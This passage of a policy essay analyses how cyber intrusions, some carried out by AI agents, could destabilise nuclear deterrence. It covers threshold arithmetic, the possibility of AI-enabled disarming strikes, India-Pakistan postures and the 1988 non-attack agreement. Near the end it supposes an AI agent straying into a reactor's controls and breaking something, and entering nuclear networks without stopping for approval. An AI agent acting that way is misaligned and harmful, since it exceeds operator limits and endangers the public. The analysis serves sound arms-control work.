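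For nuclear use, C is enormous, because the leader would have started a nuclear war that nobody else had planned. S is smaller, because a first strike that missed some of the enemy's weapons would still leave the leader's own cities in danger. If C is nine times S, the leader should act only when more than 90% sure. C is much smaller for moving mobile missiles out of their garrisons. If it is a quarter of S, the threshold is 20%.

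Intrusions are therefore far more likely to cause an alert than a launch. The alert can still be dangerous, because the rival sees missiles moving and has to judge for itself what the movement means.

Suppose a leader thinks there is a 5% chance that a rival is about to attack their country's nuclear forces. The rival would leave signs of an intrusion in 90% of cases where it planned an attack and 60% of cases where it was only spying as usual. These figures are invented, but they make it possible to compare different ways of reading the same evidence.

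| Evidence and how the leader reads it | Estimate that an attack is coming |
|---|---|
| Before finding anything | 5% |
| One intrusion, with spying known to be common | 7% |
| One intrusion, if the leader thinks only 10% of quiet periods would produce one | 32% |
| Thirteen intrusions, each counted as separate evidence | 91% |
| Thirteen intrusions, counted as one campaign | 7% |

The fourth row crosses the 90% threshold by mistake, because it counts each intrusion separately. An official might reasonably see a major effort if thirteen human teams had entered thirteen networks, since that would have taken considerable staff and planning. But one officer may be able to launch thirteen copies of an AI agent with a single order. If the leader had started at 30%, because missiles were already flying, eight intrusions counted separately would have been enough to cross the threshold.

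Routine espionage should keep officials' estimate of the chance that an intrusion is preparation for an attack low, but only if they remember how common such espionage is. A government could record the intrusions it finds in quiet years and show leaders that record in a crisis. It should also record how much it searched, since defenders who triple their searches will find more intruders even if no new ones have arrived.

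This works less well for the most sensitive networks. If foreign spies almost never get into a launch system, finding one there is good reason for alarm, and the third row may be the right one.

Weapons that would survive an attack make waiting easier, because acting early saves less. In the nuclear example, halving S raises the threshold for acting early from 90% to about 95%.

### Could AI make a disarming strike possible?

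The rule assumes that a first strike cannot destroy all of the enemy's weapons. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that a country with a large lead in AI might be able to do so by the mid-2030s. An attacker would have to find submarines and mobile launchers, destroy missile silos, keep the enemy from launching on warning and shoot down whatever survived. Pimpale thinks these tasks have mostly been too expensive, and that AI could cut the cost of designing and building military hardware to about a tenth.

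In one of his examples, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the side with the missiles wins a spending contest. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, the defender would win instead. The leading country could then afford thousands of interceptors in orbit, along with radar satellites and underwater drones to track submarines.

Pimpale thinks outright hacking of launch-on-warning systems is unlikely, though AI could find flaws that attackers could use to confuse or delay them. Acton also doubts that a cyber attack could permanently shut down a nuclear force. At best it could be a "pause button", because states have several communication systems and, given time, could send orders without electronics.

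Even a brief pause in a country's ability to launch could matter if it came with a strike. If the country has 40 mobile launchers and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all 40 is only about 13%. If hackers blocked launch orders long enough for a second round of strikes on the survivors, with the same odds, that chance would rise to about 90%.

Redundancy removes much of that gain. If the country had three separate ways to send orders, and hackers had a 70% chance of blocking each, they would block all three only about a third of the time. The chance of destroying every launcher would fall to about 39%, so the attacker would more likely than not face nuclear retaliation. The calculation also assumes that the attacker knows where every launcher is and that failures are independent. A flaw common to all three systems would make it much easier for hackers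 to block them all.

Submarines are even harder to disarm by hacking. When an American missile submarine is on patrol, only its crew knows where it is, so nobody can steal its position from a headquarters computer. Acton suggests that armies could also stop tracking their own mobile missiles after dispersing them. The satellites and drones Pimpale describes are a more serious threat to submarines than hacking, but they are expensive physical projects that a rival would notice in advance.

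*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could defeat such schemes, even against an AI far more capable than people. The paper adds that unjustified fears of a first strike could still make states quick to fire in a crisis. This seems the more immediate concern, since an adversary can fear a disarming strike long before anyone can carry one out. Trinkunas and Lin also warn that AI-processed sensor data, combined with precise conventional missiles, could endanger mobile nuclear forces.

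### India and Pakistan

Neither India nor Pakistan is close to the kind of lead that Pimpale describes, and both keep most of their warheads apart from their missiles. Separate storage protects them well against forged launch orders, because a missile without a warhead cannot carry out a nuclear strike. But it makes blocked orders more damaging, because more messages must reach more places to assemble the force before it can retaliate.

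Warning systems matter less for this pair than for the United States and Russia. Missile flights between the pair are already too short for either government to consult, so hackers who disabled a warning radar would take away little useful time. Attacks on conventional networks are more likely to cause trouble, because an attack on an ordinary air base's communications might also affect people with nuclear duties.

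Pakistan has more reason than India to fear being disarmed. Acton lists it among the states where this fear is acute, and notes that India may be moving towards a strategy of limiting the damage it would suffer in a nuclear war. Pakistani officers who found Indian agents in their network might therefore think a disarming attack more likely than Indian officers would in the same position. They could respond by assembling warheads early or letting local commanders use the short-range Nasr missile without further orders. Either step would make it easier to launch if a later order were blocked, but would give up much of the safety that separate storage provides.

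Gartzke and Lindsay judged in 2016 that each country's defences were weak enough to tempt the other to break in, but that perhaps neither had the hacking skill to do it. AI agents can make up for some of the missing skill, but they help less if the important systems are isolated from the internet.

A treaty that India and Pakistan signed on 31 December 1988 bears on such intrusions. Each country promised not to directly or indirectly undertake, encourage or take part in any action aimed at destroying or damaging the other's nuclear installations and facilities. The two governments have exchanged lists of these sites every January since 1992, including in years when they came close to war.

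The agreement does not mention computers, but its wording is not limited to particular weapons. Using software to wreck centrifuges, as Stuxnet did in Iran, would be an action aimed at causing damage. The ban on encouraging such actions would also cover a government that urged hacktivists to sabotage a reactor.

The 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan not to attack each other's nuclear facilities probably doesn't cover spying. Even if Pakistan had been behind the malware at India's Kudankulam nuclear plant, copying files from the administrative network would not have broken the agreement. Pre-positioning, in which an intruder gains access that could be used in a later attack, is harder to classify because the intruder has damaged nothing yet but may intend to. It is also unclear whether the agreement would apply if an AI agent strayed into a reactor's controls and broke something, because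 nobody had directed it there.

The 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan protects places that hold nuclear material, such as reactors, enrichment plants and fuel stores, but does not list command posts, warning radars or the links that carry launch orders. Attacking those would therefore not violate the agreement, although it could be much more dangerous than damaging a research reactor.

Exchanging lists of command networks would be more difficult than exchanging lists of reactors, because satellites have already shown rivals most of what a reactor list contains, while a list of networks would show their hackers where to look. Acton proposes that rivals promise not to carry out cyber operations against each other's nuclear forces and command systems, but admits that shared networks would make it hard to say what the promise covers. Inspectors could not check compliance, though a state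 that broke the promise would still risk discovery and similar operations in return.

His more modest proposal would be easier for India and Pakistan to adopt. Each could declare that only its head of government may approve an operation against the other's nuclear command systems, including networks that also serve conventional forces. For AI agents, the declaration would need to cover the limits an operator sets beforehand, because an agent that finds a link into a nuclear network will not stop for approval unless it is designed to.
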